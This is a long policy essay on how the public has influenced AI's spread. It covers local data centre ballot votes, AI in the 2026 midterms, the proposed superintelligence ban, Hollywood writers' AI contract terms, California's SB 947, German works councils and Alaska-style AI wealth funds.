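Harwood was the only place that rejected new limits on 3 November. Applied Digital was already building a $3 billion data centre campus on the edge of town, with Oracle as the eventual customer, so voters weren't deciding whether to have one. Many reports still described the result as a vote for data centres.

The journalists Thornton and Ford report that the company first considered neighbouring Fargo but objected to its building and franchise fees. Harwood's mayor, Blake Hankey, signed a non-disclosure agreement with the company. He told Business Insider that without the agreement the project would almost certainly have gone to Fargo, according to Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI*. Construction started 21 days after residents heard about the plan.

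*Harwood Signs Off on Data Center* (Dubensky, 2025) reports that Harwood's city council gave final approval in September 2025 while opponents pressed signs against the windows of City Hall. In KVRR's *Special City Council Meeting in Harwood Turns Contentious*, a resident recalled someone objecting that no one had voted for this, and Hankey replying, "Yes you did, at the last election." The reply is a blunt version of the argument that elected government already gives the public enough say.

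Michael Swartz, a software developer, organised a petition to require independent reviews and public hearings for future large industrial projects. The petition received 91 signatures in three days. The measure lost in November by 325 votes to 105, with only 14 more votes in favour than signatures on the petition.

The town had a strong financial reason to stay on good terms with the company. The data centre should bring in about $1.65 million a year in property tax, six times the town's total in 2024, according to Blueconomy's *Harwood, l'unica città americana che ha detto sì ai data center*. That is roughly $1,750 per resident. The measure wouldn't have applied to the existing project, but Councilman Chris Higgins feared that the company might respond by trying to remove its land, and the tax revenue, from the town. The company may have had reason to care about rules for later construction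 because it has room to expand on its 900-acre campus.

The two sides also disagreed about the wording. Swartz complained that the town had described the measure so badly on the ballot that "even I would've voted no". Hankey said the proposal itself was imprecise, would have affected any large business and would have cost too much for such a small town. Both complaints could be justified, and they show that it matters a great deal who writes the question, even when residents have chosen the subject.

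Some voters investigated for themselves. Mark Kerkvliet, who has lived in Harwood for 40 years, asked the local electricity cooperative whether the data centre would raise bills. The cooperative said no, and Kerkvliet decided that the project was good for the town, though he is not fond of data centres or AI.

### The December votes

On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, also sided with a developer. About 65% of the roughly 1,006 voters approved financing for a $6.6 billion data centre that Serverfarm was already building there, according to Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). The city may now issue up to $55 billion in bonds, which the company must repay, and will cut the project's property tax by 65% for 30 years. The city council had approved this unanimously, but opponents collected enough signatures to force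 a vote.

Debra Hobbs, a former state representative who helped lead the petition, thinks Serverfarm's spending won people over. The company had opened an office in Clarksville and given $150,000 to the school district. Supporters credit conversations with neighbours, local officials and the company.

In both Clarksville and Harwood, construction had begun and the town expected to benefit, so voters may have thought they had nothing to gain by objecting and something to lose. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same was largely true of Piqua. On 15 December, another North Dakota community will vote on whether to prohibit data centres.

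### Jobs and taxes, bills and secrecy

The industry's best argument is that data centres bring in tax revenue. According to a leaflet from the Kansas Department of Commerce (2026), Loudoun County, Virginia, received roughly $663 million in local revenue from data centres in 2022, and the benefit depends on how a state or county structures the deal. In Union County, Ohio, where Amazon has ten-year tax breaks on two data centres, the company said it paid $1.1 million in property tax in 2024. A local trustee quoted in WVXU's *Jerome Township puts pause on new data center development for nine months* (2025) called data centres a poor return on investment.

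The argument about jobs is weaker. Serverfarm's project should create a little over 200 permanent jobs, or up to $33 million of investment per job. Applied Digital also promises about 200, at $15 million each. Construction employs many more people, but only until the building is finished. Still, 200 jobs would be a lot in a town of 940, and some places have few alternatives. In Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026), Mayor Ted Neitzke says the greater worry is what happens to schools and roads without any development.

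Opponents most often mention electricity bills. In Arkansas, for example, the utility Entergy decided to charge customers extra for three power projects, including a solar site that will serve a Google data centre. A state senator has since filed legislation to make data centres pay the full cost of their power. OpenAI promised on 5 November to pay the full cost of its own power. If companies keep such promises, the complaint about bills should become much weaker, although data centres would still make noise.

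The other common complaint is secrecy. Non-disclosure agreements like Hankey's keep residents from learning about a project while they could still influence it. Even public meetings don't always inform residents in time. Clarksville held several on zoning and other approvals, but Hobbs says many people still didn't know about the project until construction began.

Companies have also spent money to try to win these votes. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, says technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group is not a neutral source, but if its figure is roughly right, the spending had very little effect on the results. This counts against the worry that AI companies could easily capture any form of public participation, but they have other ways to get a project approved, including going to court.

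### How much building the votes stop

A company that already has permission to build often has a vested right to continue even if the rules later change. This right depends on state law and on how far the project has got. WVXU expects most permitted projects in Ohio to go ahead.

Some developers claim rights that predate the dispute. In 2022 Olyphant, Pennsylvania, approved a warehouse complex. ERCOR Triboro later bought the land for data centres and sued the borough in June 2026, arguing that the zoning already allowed them. WVIA's *Olyphant Council sides with data center developer over pleas from residents* (2026) describes a three-hour meeting at which one resident after another asked the council not to settle. The council voted 5–2 to settle and accepted the company's offer of a $101 million benefits agreement. The borough's solicitor said that the settlement preserved conditions on the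 project, whereas losing in court might have left none.

Urbana, Ohio, faces a similar choice. Thor Equities sued the city after a moratorium and zoning changes blocked its plans. Thor has offered to pay the city $50 million if it is allowed to build. If the city keeps fighting the lawsuit and loses, it could owe more than $100 million. In November, 77% of Urbana's voters approved a cap of 7.5 megawatts and 73% recalled the mayor, but it is unclear whether the cap affects Thor's proposal.

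States can also overrule their towns. Ohio's constitution lets cities govern themselves in local matters, but their rules generally can't conflict with the state's general laws, so a legislature that wanted more data centres might be able to weaken the new caps. The group Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures for a state constitutional amendment that would prohibit data centres above 25 megawatts, which the legislature couldn't repeal by passing an ordinary law. The group hopes to hold the vote in 2027. Other states are also moving towards restriction. New York's governor ordered a one-year ban on large data centres, according to PBS's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*.

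A local limit may move a data centre elsewhere, as Fargo's fees did. Suppose each town has a 90% chance of refusing a data centre, independently of the others, and a developer can approach 20 towns. The chance that all 20 refuse is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the developer finds a site about 88% of the time. Real towns' decisions aren't independent, and few towns have the land and power that a large campus needs. But separate local votes are still a weak way to limit the total number of data centres.

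Tom's Hardware reports that more than 300 local bans across the US have so far delayed only three projects. Their combined capacity is 2.3 gigawatts, about 6% of the 38 gigawatts that companies expect to bring into operation by 2027. This probably understates the effect, because it is hard to count projects that companies abandon early or never propose, and the November measures are too recent to have done much. National Law Review also points out that if new data centres become harder to build, the owners of existing ones face less competition and may be able to charge higher rents, a result few voters can have wanted.

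### Is a vote on a building a vote on AI?

Voters mostly seem to have been judging the data centres themselves rather than AI in general. National Law Review identifies concerns about electricity demand, size, community input, incentives and the pace of approvals. Angela Huffman, who organised opposition in Upper Sandusky, does not oppose AI in general. Ben Blomgren won a council seat in Farmington, Minnesota, after opposing a data centre there. He said in La Nación's *Voter turnout spiked in Minnesota communities linked to hyperscale data centers* that few people mind living near a petrol station but many would mind a refinery.

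Some voters surely had AI itself in mind. A call centre worker might have voted for a ban out of fear for their job, but they couldn't say so on the ballot. The ban also wouldn't protect the job, because the AI models could run in another state.

Local votes suit decisions about noise, water and land, since most of the people affected can vote, but they are poorly suited to decisions about AI's effects on work and political power. Harwood's 430 voters could hardly speak for everyone whose job might change because of computers on the edge of their town. If enough places refused data centres, computing power might become scarce and AI development might slow, and AI stocks did fall sharply after the election. But nobody in Piqua voted on how fast AI should develop, which advocates of a global citizens' assembly want the public to decide.

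None of these campaigns needed a forecast of when general AI will arrive, but some came too late to affect the data centre itself. In Harwood, construction had started 14 months before the vote. Rules set before a company proposes a data centre avoid this problem, which is an advantage of the Ohio caps.

Supporters of data centres rely on a forecast that demand for computing will last. Clarksville has promised 30 years of tax breaks. Opponents in Harwood pointed to Janesville, where a car factory closed and left the city with a large bill for cleaning up the site.

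### AI in the midterms

Voters could also choose candidates who shared their views. In Farmington, 48% more people voted in the council race than in 2022, and in nearby Faribault 61% more did, although unusually large fields of candidates contributed to both increases. In Pine Island, where an opponent of Google's data centre won the mayor's race in a landslide, turnout rose no faster than in the state as a whole.

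AI's effect on the congressional results is harder to determine. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown labelled Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and won 50% to 45.1%. But Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, told FOX 2 Detroit that it was difficult to attribute candidates' defeats directly to data centres, because voters connected the centres to the cost of living in general.

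In November 2026, the AI policy publication Transformer wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This is compatible with the exit poll, since a lifelong Democrat can sincerely call data centres a major factor in voting for Brown even if they would have voted for him anyway.

AI may still greatly affect what Congress does next. Transformer found that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and groups favouring AI safety had done well, and it thought strong legislation had become much more likely. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, also from November, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses and children's use of chatbots as well as electricity bills, so the new members have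 a wider range of promises to keep than the local measures suggest.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most drastic proposal before Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

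The bill concerns Lazar and Pascal's question of whether anyone should build such a technology at all. Legislators would decide this on the public's behalf, so people would participate much less directly than in a vote in Piqua. But the decision would apply to the companies themselves, not only to the location of their data centres.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the ban "would criminalize today's AI". The strength of that objection depends on how broadly the precursor traits are described. A broad description, such as an AI that helps to improve other AI models, could cover systems that millions of people already use, while a narrow one might be easy for companies to avoid.

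Casar has since called for a more limited ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and described the ban as a priority for the next Congress. Even this ban would be hard to define. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that companies have already made some progress towards recursive self-improvement, so legislators would have to decide how much AI may contribute to building better AI.

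President Trump opposes slowing AI down and could veto either version. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so supporters would probably need many Republican votes. In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again urged a pause. The case for the bill's pause depends heavily on when superintelligence is expected. Someone who expects it in 2060 could support banning it and still see no reason to stop work on advanced AI now.

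## Workers bargaining over AI, and the laws they win

A national pause on advanced AI would need both houses of Congress and probably the president, but a union that wants limits on AI in its own workplace needs only the employer's agreement. Union members also have more leverage than people who answer a consultation, who can't make officials act on their answers. Workers can strike until the employer offers better terms, and a signed contract binds both sides.

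This power depends on the employer needing the people who walk out, so it shrinks where AI can do their work during the strike. Nurses would be hard to replace that way, because much of their job is physical. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for the health company Kaiser Permanente, might be easier to replace. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that Pillion has struggled with software that scores her empathy because her voice is hoarse. Some workers with the best reasons to complain about AI at work may therefore be the least able to strike over it.

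### The Hollywood writers

About 11,500 film and television writers, members of the Writers Guild of America, went on strike on 2 May 2023. They demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that studios not treat its output as source material, and that nobody train AI on scripts written under the contract. The studios, which negotiate together, rejected these demands and offered annual meetings to discuss new technology.

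The writers' strike lasted 148 days, according to The Nation's *The WGA Wins Its Strike, but California Workers Face Uncertainty*. Actors began their own strike in July, which increased the pressure on the studios. Striking was costly for the writers too. Days after they reached a deal, Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have given strikers in California unemployment benefits, so a union there still has to win before its members run out of savings.

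The contract contained four main terms on AI:

- Text generated by AI doesn't count as a writer's work or as source material, so a studio can't use it to reduce a writer's pay or credit.
- A studio can't require a writer to use AI writing software, though a writer may use it if the studio consents.
- A studio must tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI.
- The guild may still argue that training AI on its members' scripts is illegal or breaks the contract.

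The term on source material removes a financial incentive to have a model write the first draft. Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for an original script and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without the rule, it could have a model produce a poor draft and pay a writer $40,000 to fix it. Under the rule, the studio may still use the model, but the draft doesn't count as source material, so the writer earns the full $100,000.

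The contract's term on AI training is much weaker than what the writers had asked for. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) lists the guild's ability to challenge such training among the key terms, but the contract doesn't stop the training. It also doesn't require studios to buy as many scripts as before. Its minimum staffing rules for television may protect more jobs than its AI terms do, because a studio must hire the required number of writers however good the software becomes.

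The guild's members elect its leaders and vote on contracts, and 99% of those who voted approved this one. The writers wanted protection from software that studios could already buy, so the contract did not rely on a forecast of general AI.

#### The 2026 round

The next round was much calmer. In April 2026 the guild and the studios announced a tentative agreement after about three weeks of talks, which insiders called "way more productive" than those of 2023, according to TheWrap's *WGA, AMPTP Make Tentative Agreement Official*. Fortune (2026) reported that the deal was expected to include more protections against AI, but the two sides had not yet published the terms. The guild's announcement, quoted in Ulaby's (2026) *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union*, emphasised issues other than AI, beginning with larger company contributions to the health plan. It also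 said the deal built on the gains of 2023 and would help with unpaid work.

AI was one of several demands, and a union that uses its leverage to win health insurance has less left for AI. The studios may also have settled quickly because they remembered the cost of the last strike. Outsiders can't easily tell whether better AI had already weakened the writers' position.

The clearest change is that the contract lasts four years instead of the usual three. If it follows directly from the old one, it will run until spring 2030. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, studios could stop needing writers before then, and they would still be bound by the contract's AI terms until it expired. But union contracts usually prohibit strikes while they are in force, so the guild would probably have to wait until 2030 to strike for stronger terms. A writer who expects rapid progress might accept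 that, because the guild could have less bargaining power in 2029 than it had in 2026.

### The No Robo Bosses Act

A contract protects only the people it covers, so California's unions turned to the legislature to reach everyone else. The state's union federation proposed SB 947 and campaigned for it, and Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it.

The unions' leverage here was political. In February 2026, labour leaders from Nevada and other states with early presidential primaries told Newsom that they wouldn't support a run for president unless he was tougher on AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026). The technology industry has political leverage too. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Meta, OpenAI and the investor Andreessen Horowitz had set up committees to support pro-AI candidates. It also quoted Julie Salley,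 a consultant to a state assembly committee, warning that hurting the companies' profits would also hurt the state.

#### What employers have to do

The law covers discipline and dismissal, and applies to software that produces a score, classification or recommendation. An employer may never rely on such a system alone. If the system's output is the main basis for the decision, the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) sets out these steps:

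1. The employer has a person check whether other information, or the data behind the output, supports the decision.
2. If the reviewer can't confirm the output, or finds it wrong, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.
3. When the employer announces the decision, it gives the employee a separate written notice in plain language. The notice states that the employer relied mainly on the system and that a person confirmed the result, and it names someone to contact.
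4. If the employee asks, the employer describes which of their data the system used.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a system that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. If a reviewer checks the employee's file and finds that the employee was on legally protected leave, the employer can't use the flag to dismiss them.

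The law seems to let the reviewer look only at the timecards, which would make the check less effective because they would show the same absences that the software had counted. The version before the legislature in June required an "independent investigation", which would have been harder to satisfy with timecards alone.

The fine is $500 per violation. Suppose a careful review takes three hours and costs $180. If the fine were the only risk, an employer would save money on average by skipping the review unless its chance of getting caught was above 36%. Officials who sue can also seek damages, which raises the risk. But an employer that hides its use of the system won't send the notice that would alert the employee.

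The law tries to deal with this by making the employer prove that it complied, once somebody shows that it used such a system. However, that clause refers to "disciplinary or deactivation" decisions, while the rest of the law covers discipline and termination. "Deactivation" seems to be left over from a draft that covered gig workers. An employer could argue that it doesn't have to prove compliance in an ordinary dismissal case.

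#### What the unions gave up

Newsom had vetoed the previous year's bill because he thought it required notice for even harmless tools and restricted the use of customer ratings too broadly. The new bill omitted both provisions from the start. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis from June, show how much more the unions lost during the session. An earlier analysis from the California Legislature also describes limits on pay-setting that were later removed.

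| Issue | Earlier versions | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent contractors | Covered | Not covered |
| Human review | Independent investigation | Confirmation, which may use the system's own data |
| Access to data | A copy of the last 12 months | A description |
| Lawsuits | Workers could sue for damages | Enforcement by the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |
| Predicting workers' behaviour | Not allowed as a basis for employment decisions | No general ban |
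| Using personal data to set pay | Restricted | Not restricted |

The change to the bill's wording on prediction matters for unions. The committee's analysis describes Perceptryx, a product that uses staff surveys and personnel records to estimate where workers are likely to organise, and includes a "Union Vulnerability Index". The June version of the bill would have stopped employers from predicting that workers would exercise their legal rights or punishing them for it. The signed law prohibits systems that "predict and take adverse action". So an employer can probably still use software to find out which warehouse is likely to unionise, as long as it doesn't use the software to punish anyone there.

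#### The employers' objections

More than 50 organisations opposed the June version, including Uber, Lyft and the League of California Cities, whose members are employers too. In a joint letter, business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill covered low-risk software, that any misstep would lead to expensive lawsuits even for the smallest firms, and that the bill would discourage tools that could reduce bias. The chamber also complained of "overly broad definitions", according to Mondaq.

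The later cuts addressed part of this criticism by removing workers' explicit right to sue for damages, although another California law may still let them sue for penalties on the state's behalf. The complaint about definitions remains fair, since the law doesn't define "primarily". The point about bias is harder to assess. A good system might treat people more fairly than a supervisor with a grudge, but the law doesn't prohibit using such a system, and a fair score should usually hold up under review.

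The Assembly passed the bill 53 to 14, and the Senate agreed 28 to 10. The bill that made Engaged California permanent met no such opposition, but it required nothing of employers.

#### Seven out of nine

SB 947 was one of nine AI bills that unions wanted in 2026, and Johnson reports that they won seven. Newsom vetoed the other two, which would have protected health care workers. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the union federation, said there was still work to do, especially on AI in health care.

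One of the laws they won, AB 1883, stops employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer someone's emotional state, except for safety, according to National Law Review. The law might help Pillion, but her employer could argue that empathy is a skill, not an emotion.

SB 947 takes effect more than 20 months after Newsom vetoed its predecessor. The writers' strike brought results far sooner, but the law covers many more people. The law doesn't depend on a forecast of general AI, and Gonzalez objects to how some forecasts influence policy. In May she called Newsom's order on displaced workers "lacking" and said that accepting mass job losses as inevitable was "a political decision", according to HSJ Chronicle's *Can CA help its workers survive the AI disruption?*. She would rather decide in advance that people should keep doing certain jobs, such as teaching.

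### German works councils

Works councils give German employees another way to influence how their employers use AI. Employees in any workplace with at least five employees can elect one, whether or not they belong to a union. The law gives the council rights over particular decisions, including a veto over technology that could monitor staff, but doesn't let it call a strike. If the council and the employer can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides.

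This right covers a lot of AI, because software that helps people work often records what they do. Südwesttextil's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper from an employers' association, acknowledges that AI systems regularly need the council's agreement, since the right applies whenever monitoring is theoretically possible. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) advises companies to check early whether they have to involve the council.

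Councils often lack the expertise to use these rights well. A 2021 law tried to fix this by no longer requiring councils to show that they need an outside expert when they have to assess AI. The employer pays, but the two sides must still agree on the expert and the fee.

Few councils have used the right. *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports on a 2025 survey of 440 German workplaces, all with a works council and mostly in industries where AI is common. The survey covered managers at every workplace and council members at 233. Of the councils, 17% had called in an expert under the 2021 law, compared with 16% a year earlier. Having enough advice already doesn't explain the low use, since the share of councils in workplaces using AI that said they had enough outside advice fell from 47% to 33%.

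The cost may be part of the explanation. The right applies only to AI, so an employer that doesn't want to pay has a reason to call its new system ordinary software. In 28% of the councils surveyed, members said they disagreed with management about what counts as AI, up from 22%.

Other results were more encouraging for the councils. The number of workplaces with an agreement specifically about AI rose from 4 to 31, or from about 2% to 13% of those where the researchers interviewed the council. The two surveys covered partly different workplaces, but the number also rose among those that took part in both, from 2 to 12. More councils also said management gave them enough information to understand the AI in use, though only 37% did.

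Only 35% of the councils were regularly involved when management was planning what new technology to introduce, compared with 53% when management introduced it. This timing remains a problem because, once a company has chosen and paid for a system, the council can probably change its settings more easily than get it cancelled.

The survey can't show whether councils protect jobs, because it included no workplaces without one. Among managers who used AI and saw productivity gains, 40% said the gains went at least partly toward cutting staff. Under German law, councils can't forbid layoffs, but they can usually insist on compensation for large ones.

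A works council's veto comes from the law, so unlike a union's power to strike, it doesn't weaken when AI can do the employees' work, as long as there are still employees to elect the council and the legislature doesn't repeal the right. American employers couldn't easily copy this arrangement, because federal labour law prohibits them from setting up or financing a body that bargains with them on their employees' behalf.

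### Who isn't at the table

The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that union contracts covered about 11% of US employees in 2025. Slightly fewer were union members, because contracts also cover coworkers who don't join. About a third of public-sector employees were members, compared with only about 6% in the private sector. Finance and technical services, where AI can already do much of the work, are among the least unionised industries. Most Americans whose jobs AI might change have no union contract through which to negotiate.

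Laws like SB 947 fill some of this gap because they protect employees whether or not they have a union. Union members can give up the law's protections if their contract says so clearly and has its own safeguards against management by software. Their negotiators can therefore trade those protections for higher pay or stronger rules, an option other employees don't have.

Self-employed people are in a weaker position because SB 947 doesn't cover them and US competition law generally treats independent contractors who bargain together over prices as a cartel. One exception is a 2025 California law that lets ride-hailing drivers form unions, so they could try to negotiate the protection from automated deactivation that the legislature removed from SB 947.

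People who haven't been hired yet have no vote in a union either, and existing members may be tempted to protect themselves at the newcomers' expense. If a firm with 1,000 employees promises never to lay anyone off because of AI, but 10% leave each year and it replaces none of them, it will have about 590 employees after five years. It will have kept its promise without having to send any of California's new notices about automation, which apply to layoffs of 50 or more people within 30 days. The whole loss falls on people who would otherwise have been hired for those 410 jobs. SB 947 doesn't help them, because it doesn't cover hiring. German councils can do somewhat more, since the 2021 law confirms that they have a say over an employer's selection criteria even when AI draws them up. In the German survey, about 11% of workplaces used AI to screen applications.

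Consumers' interests sometimes match workers'. Patients, for example, have as much reason as nurses to want a person to check an AI system's advice. But unions in California also backed a bill to protect truck drivers from autonomous vehicles, which Governor Newsom vetoed twice. Shoppers might have paid more for deliveries under such a law. Unions have no particular duty to find out whether it would have made other motorists safer or less safe, which depends on how well the trucks drive.

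## The Alaska Permanent Fund and proposals to share AI's gains

People who can't get hired can't bargain for a share of an employer's profits, but a government can pay them a share. Since 1982, Alaska has used oil money to give nearly every resident an equal yearly payment from the Alaska Permanent Fund, whether or not they have a job. Several politicians and AI companies now want something similar for AI. Alaska's voters had binding power over how much of the oil money to save, but not over how to spend the fund's earnings. The proposals for AI mostly leave the public with even less power than that.

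### Saving the oil money

Construction of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline began in 1974, and many of the state's leaders wanted to protect some of the coming oil money from day-to-day spending. Alaska's constitution didn't allow them to reserve revenue for one purpose, so they had to amend it, which requires a popular vote. The legislature wrote the amendment and put it on the ballot in November 1976. Voters approved it by 75,588 to 38,518, or 66%, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *A Legacy of Stewardship for Generations*.

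According to Ballotpedia's *Alaska Ballot Proposition 2, Permanent Fund Amendment (1976)*, the amendment puts at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties and lease rentals, and of certain federal mineral payments, into the fund. The state may invest that money but not spend it. A percentage works at any oil price, so voters didn't have to know how much money would come in. They did have to expect some, but the pipeline was well under way, so that was a much safer forecast than any date for general AI.

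It also helped that the money hadn't arrived yet. Cole argues in *The Permanent Fund at 50* that it was still an abstraction in 1976, so deciding to live without it was easier. This is a good reason to settle the rules for an AI windfall before anyone's budget depends on it.

The ballot measure didn't create a dividend. Under the amendment, the fund's income goes into the state's general budget unless a law provides otherwise, so the legislature could decide what to do with the earnings.

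In 1980 the legislature set up a corporation with six trustees to manage the fund, and approved a dividend. The original plan would have paid residents $50 for each year they had lived in Alaska since it became a state in 1959. A newcomer would have received $50 and a resident since statehood more than $1,000. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the US Supreme Court ruled that this denied newcomers equal protection of the law. The legislature switched to equal payments, and the first cheques, for $1,000, went out that year, six years after Alaskans voted to create the fund.

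### Who controls the dividend

The legislature later tied the dividend to the fund's average income over five years, so the amount varied a lot. It fell to $331 in 1984, reached $1,964 in 2000 and was down to $846 by 2005, according to *Alaska Permanent Fund*.

In 1999, oil fell as low as $9 a barrel and legislators were struggling to balance the budget, according to Must Read Alaska's *Way-back machine*. They called a special election to ask whether the state could use part of the fund's earnings. Voters said no by 153,996 to 30,994, or 83%, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska 1999 ballot measures*. The vote was advisory, but legislators largely respected it for more than a decade.

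Then oil prices fell again. In 2016 the legislature set aside the full amount that its formula required for dividends, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half. One sitting legislator and two former ones sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment meant the governor could not veto the money. The Alaska Supreme Court upheld the veto in an opinion published by FindLaw. It held that the fund's income has to go through the ordinary budget process, where the governor can cut it, so the formula was only a guide.

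In 2018 the legislature passed SB 26, which lets the state draw a set percentage of the fund's value each year to pay for public services as well as dividends, roughly what 83% of voters had advised against. Legislators now set the dividend in each year's budget. It was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the findings in the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The first dividend was also $1,000, but after inflation the 2025 payment was worth less than a third as much.

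Alaskans can't easily reverse these decisions themselves. They may propose ordinary laws by petition, but not constitutional amendments or spending.

| Decision | Who makes it in Alaska |
|---|---|
| Spending the fund's principal | Voters, after two-thirds of each house proposes an amendment |
| Lowering the 25% deposit | Voters, in the same way |
| Choosing investments | The trustees, within limits in state law |
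| Spending the earnings | The legislature, subject to the governor's veto |
| Setting the dividend | The legislature, subject to the governor's veto |

Even the trustees' role is set by ordinary law. In 2000, voters rejected an amendment that would have written the fund's management by a public corporation into the constitution, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska Measure 3, Permanent Fund Public Corporation Amendment (2000)*.

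The principal, which only voters can release, has survived several budget crises, but the dividend has not held up as well. Giving voters control of the dividend too would not necessarily have been better. Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980, which Cole considers a mistake, so when oil revenue fell the state had few other ways to pay for schools. Voters might well have chosen their own dividend over funding for other people's schools.

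### Proposals for AI

#### A fund that owns half the companies

Senator Bernie Sanders cites Alaska as a precedent for S. 4825, his bill to put half the stock of large AI companies into a federal fund. The bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI services, AI data centres, the hardware inside them or advanced robotics. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones to the fund, so every existing shareholder's stake would halve. The fund would receive half of each class of stock, including the special voting shares that keep some founders in control.

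Seven commissioners would vote the shares and choose directors for the companies' boards. Those directors could put workers' welfare or public safety ahead of profit. The president would have to pick the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a majority, but it would need the support of at least one other shareholder to pass one. It would have to publish its votes every quarter, but the public would have no direct say in them.

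*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, estimates that the fund could pay everyone more than $1,000 a year. This is consistent with distributing 5% of $7 trillion, which is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. But those payments would use up the whole yearly distribution, leaving nothing for the health care and housing that the bill also mentions. The bill has the same weakness as Alaska's dividend, because Congress would decide how to divide the money and could send out no cheques at all. It also lacks Alaska's main protection, because a later Congress could abolish the fund by passing an ordinary law.

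Finding the cash to distribute would also be difficult. Under the bill, no distribution may require the fund to sell its shares, so most of the money would have to come from the companies' dividends, which are usually small when companies are growing fast.

Many people who would receive the payment already own part of these companies through their pensions. Eight large technology companies make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Suppose someone has $100,000 in a fund that tracks that index, and AI accounts for half the value of those eight companies. Halving that person's share of the AI businesses would cost them about $10,000, or roughly ten years of payments. Someone with no savings would lose nothing and receive the same payment, which is presumably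 what Sanders intends.

The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, objects that a single owner would have directors on the boards of competing companies. US antitrust law generally prohibits one person from serving on two such boards, because it makes collusion easy. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate the companies' competitive conduct, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the directors had the same official goals. The objection is strong, because if the commission told every company to release models more slowly for safety, it would be hard to tell whether it was governing well or running a cartel.

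#### Stakes that companies offer

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a "public wealth fund" that would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that adopt AI, and could distribute its returns directly to citizens. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes the main passage. Policymakers and AI companies would work out together how to finance the fund, so the companies would have a large role in deciding how much they pay. The proposal leaves open who would vote any shares the fund held.

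*El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, by Hill and Menke, describes a more specific plan from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI would each give the government 5% of their shares, worth about $800 billion in total. Hill and Menke criticise the plan because the government would eventually use up the trust. If it sold a tenth of the original shares each year while prices rose 10% a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over a decade. That would pay each US resident an average of roughly $410 a year until the shares ran out. A permanent fund of the same size that paid out 5% a year would start at about $118 per resident but could continue indefinitely.

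OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake in the company (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Sanders was unimpressed by offers of about this size. He told the Associated Press that people like Altman and President Trump might be thinking "maybe we'll buy off the public".

Trump prefers voluntary stakes. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reports that officials have considered putting AI shares into a sovereign wealth fund or into "Trump Accounts", the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. As of July the White House had published no details. Shares in the accounts would belong to the children rather than to the government, which owns its stake in Intel. Trump told CNBC in November that he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems such as insider trading,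 CBS News reported.

#### Capital for everyone

California Governor Gavin Newsom has called for a national fund with a "major stake" in the AI economy, CBS News reported in June (*California Gov. Gavin Newsom proposes federal billionaire tax*). In his 21 May order on displaced workers, he also told state agencies to explore worker ownership and "universal basic capital" (California Governor's Office, 2026).

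Universal basic capital gives everyone assets that produce income, such as shares, whereas universal basic income gives everyone regular cash. In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Saffron Huang of Anthropic and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI argue for introducing universal basic capital before advanced AI arrives, because AI's owners may later be powerful enough to avoid paying for redistribution. They suggest, for example, that a trucking company could hand over shares in return for permission to run driverless lorries, and that displaced drivers could receive some of those shares.

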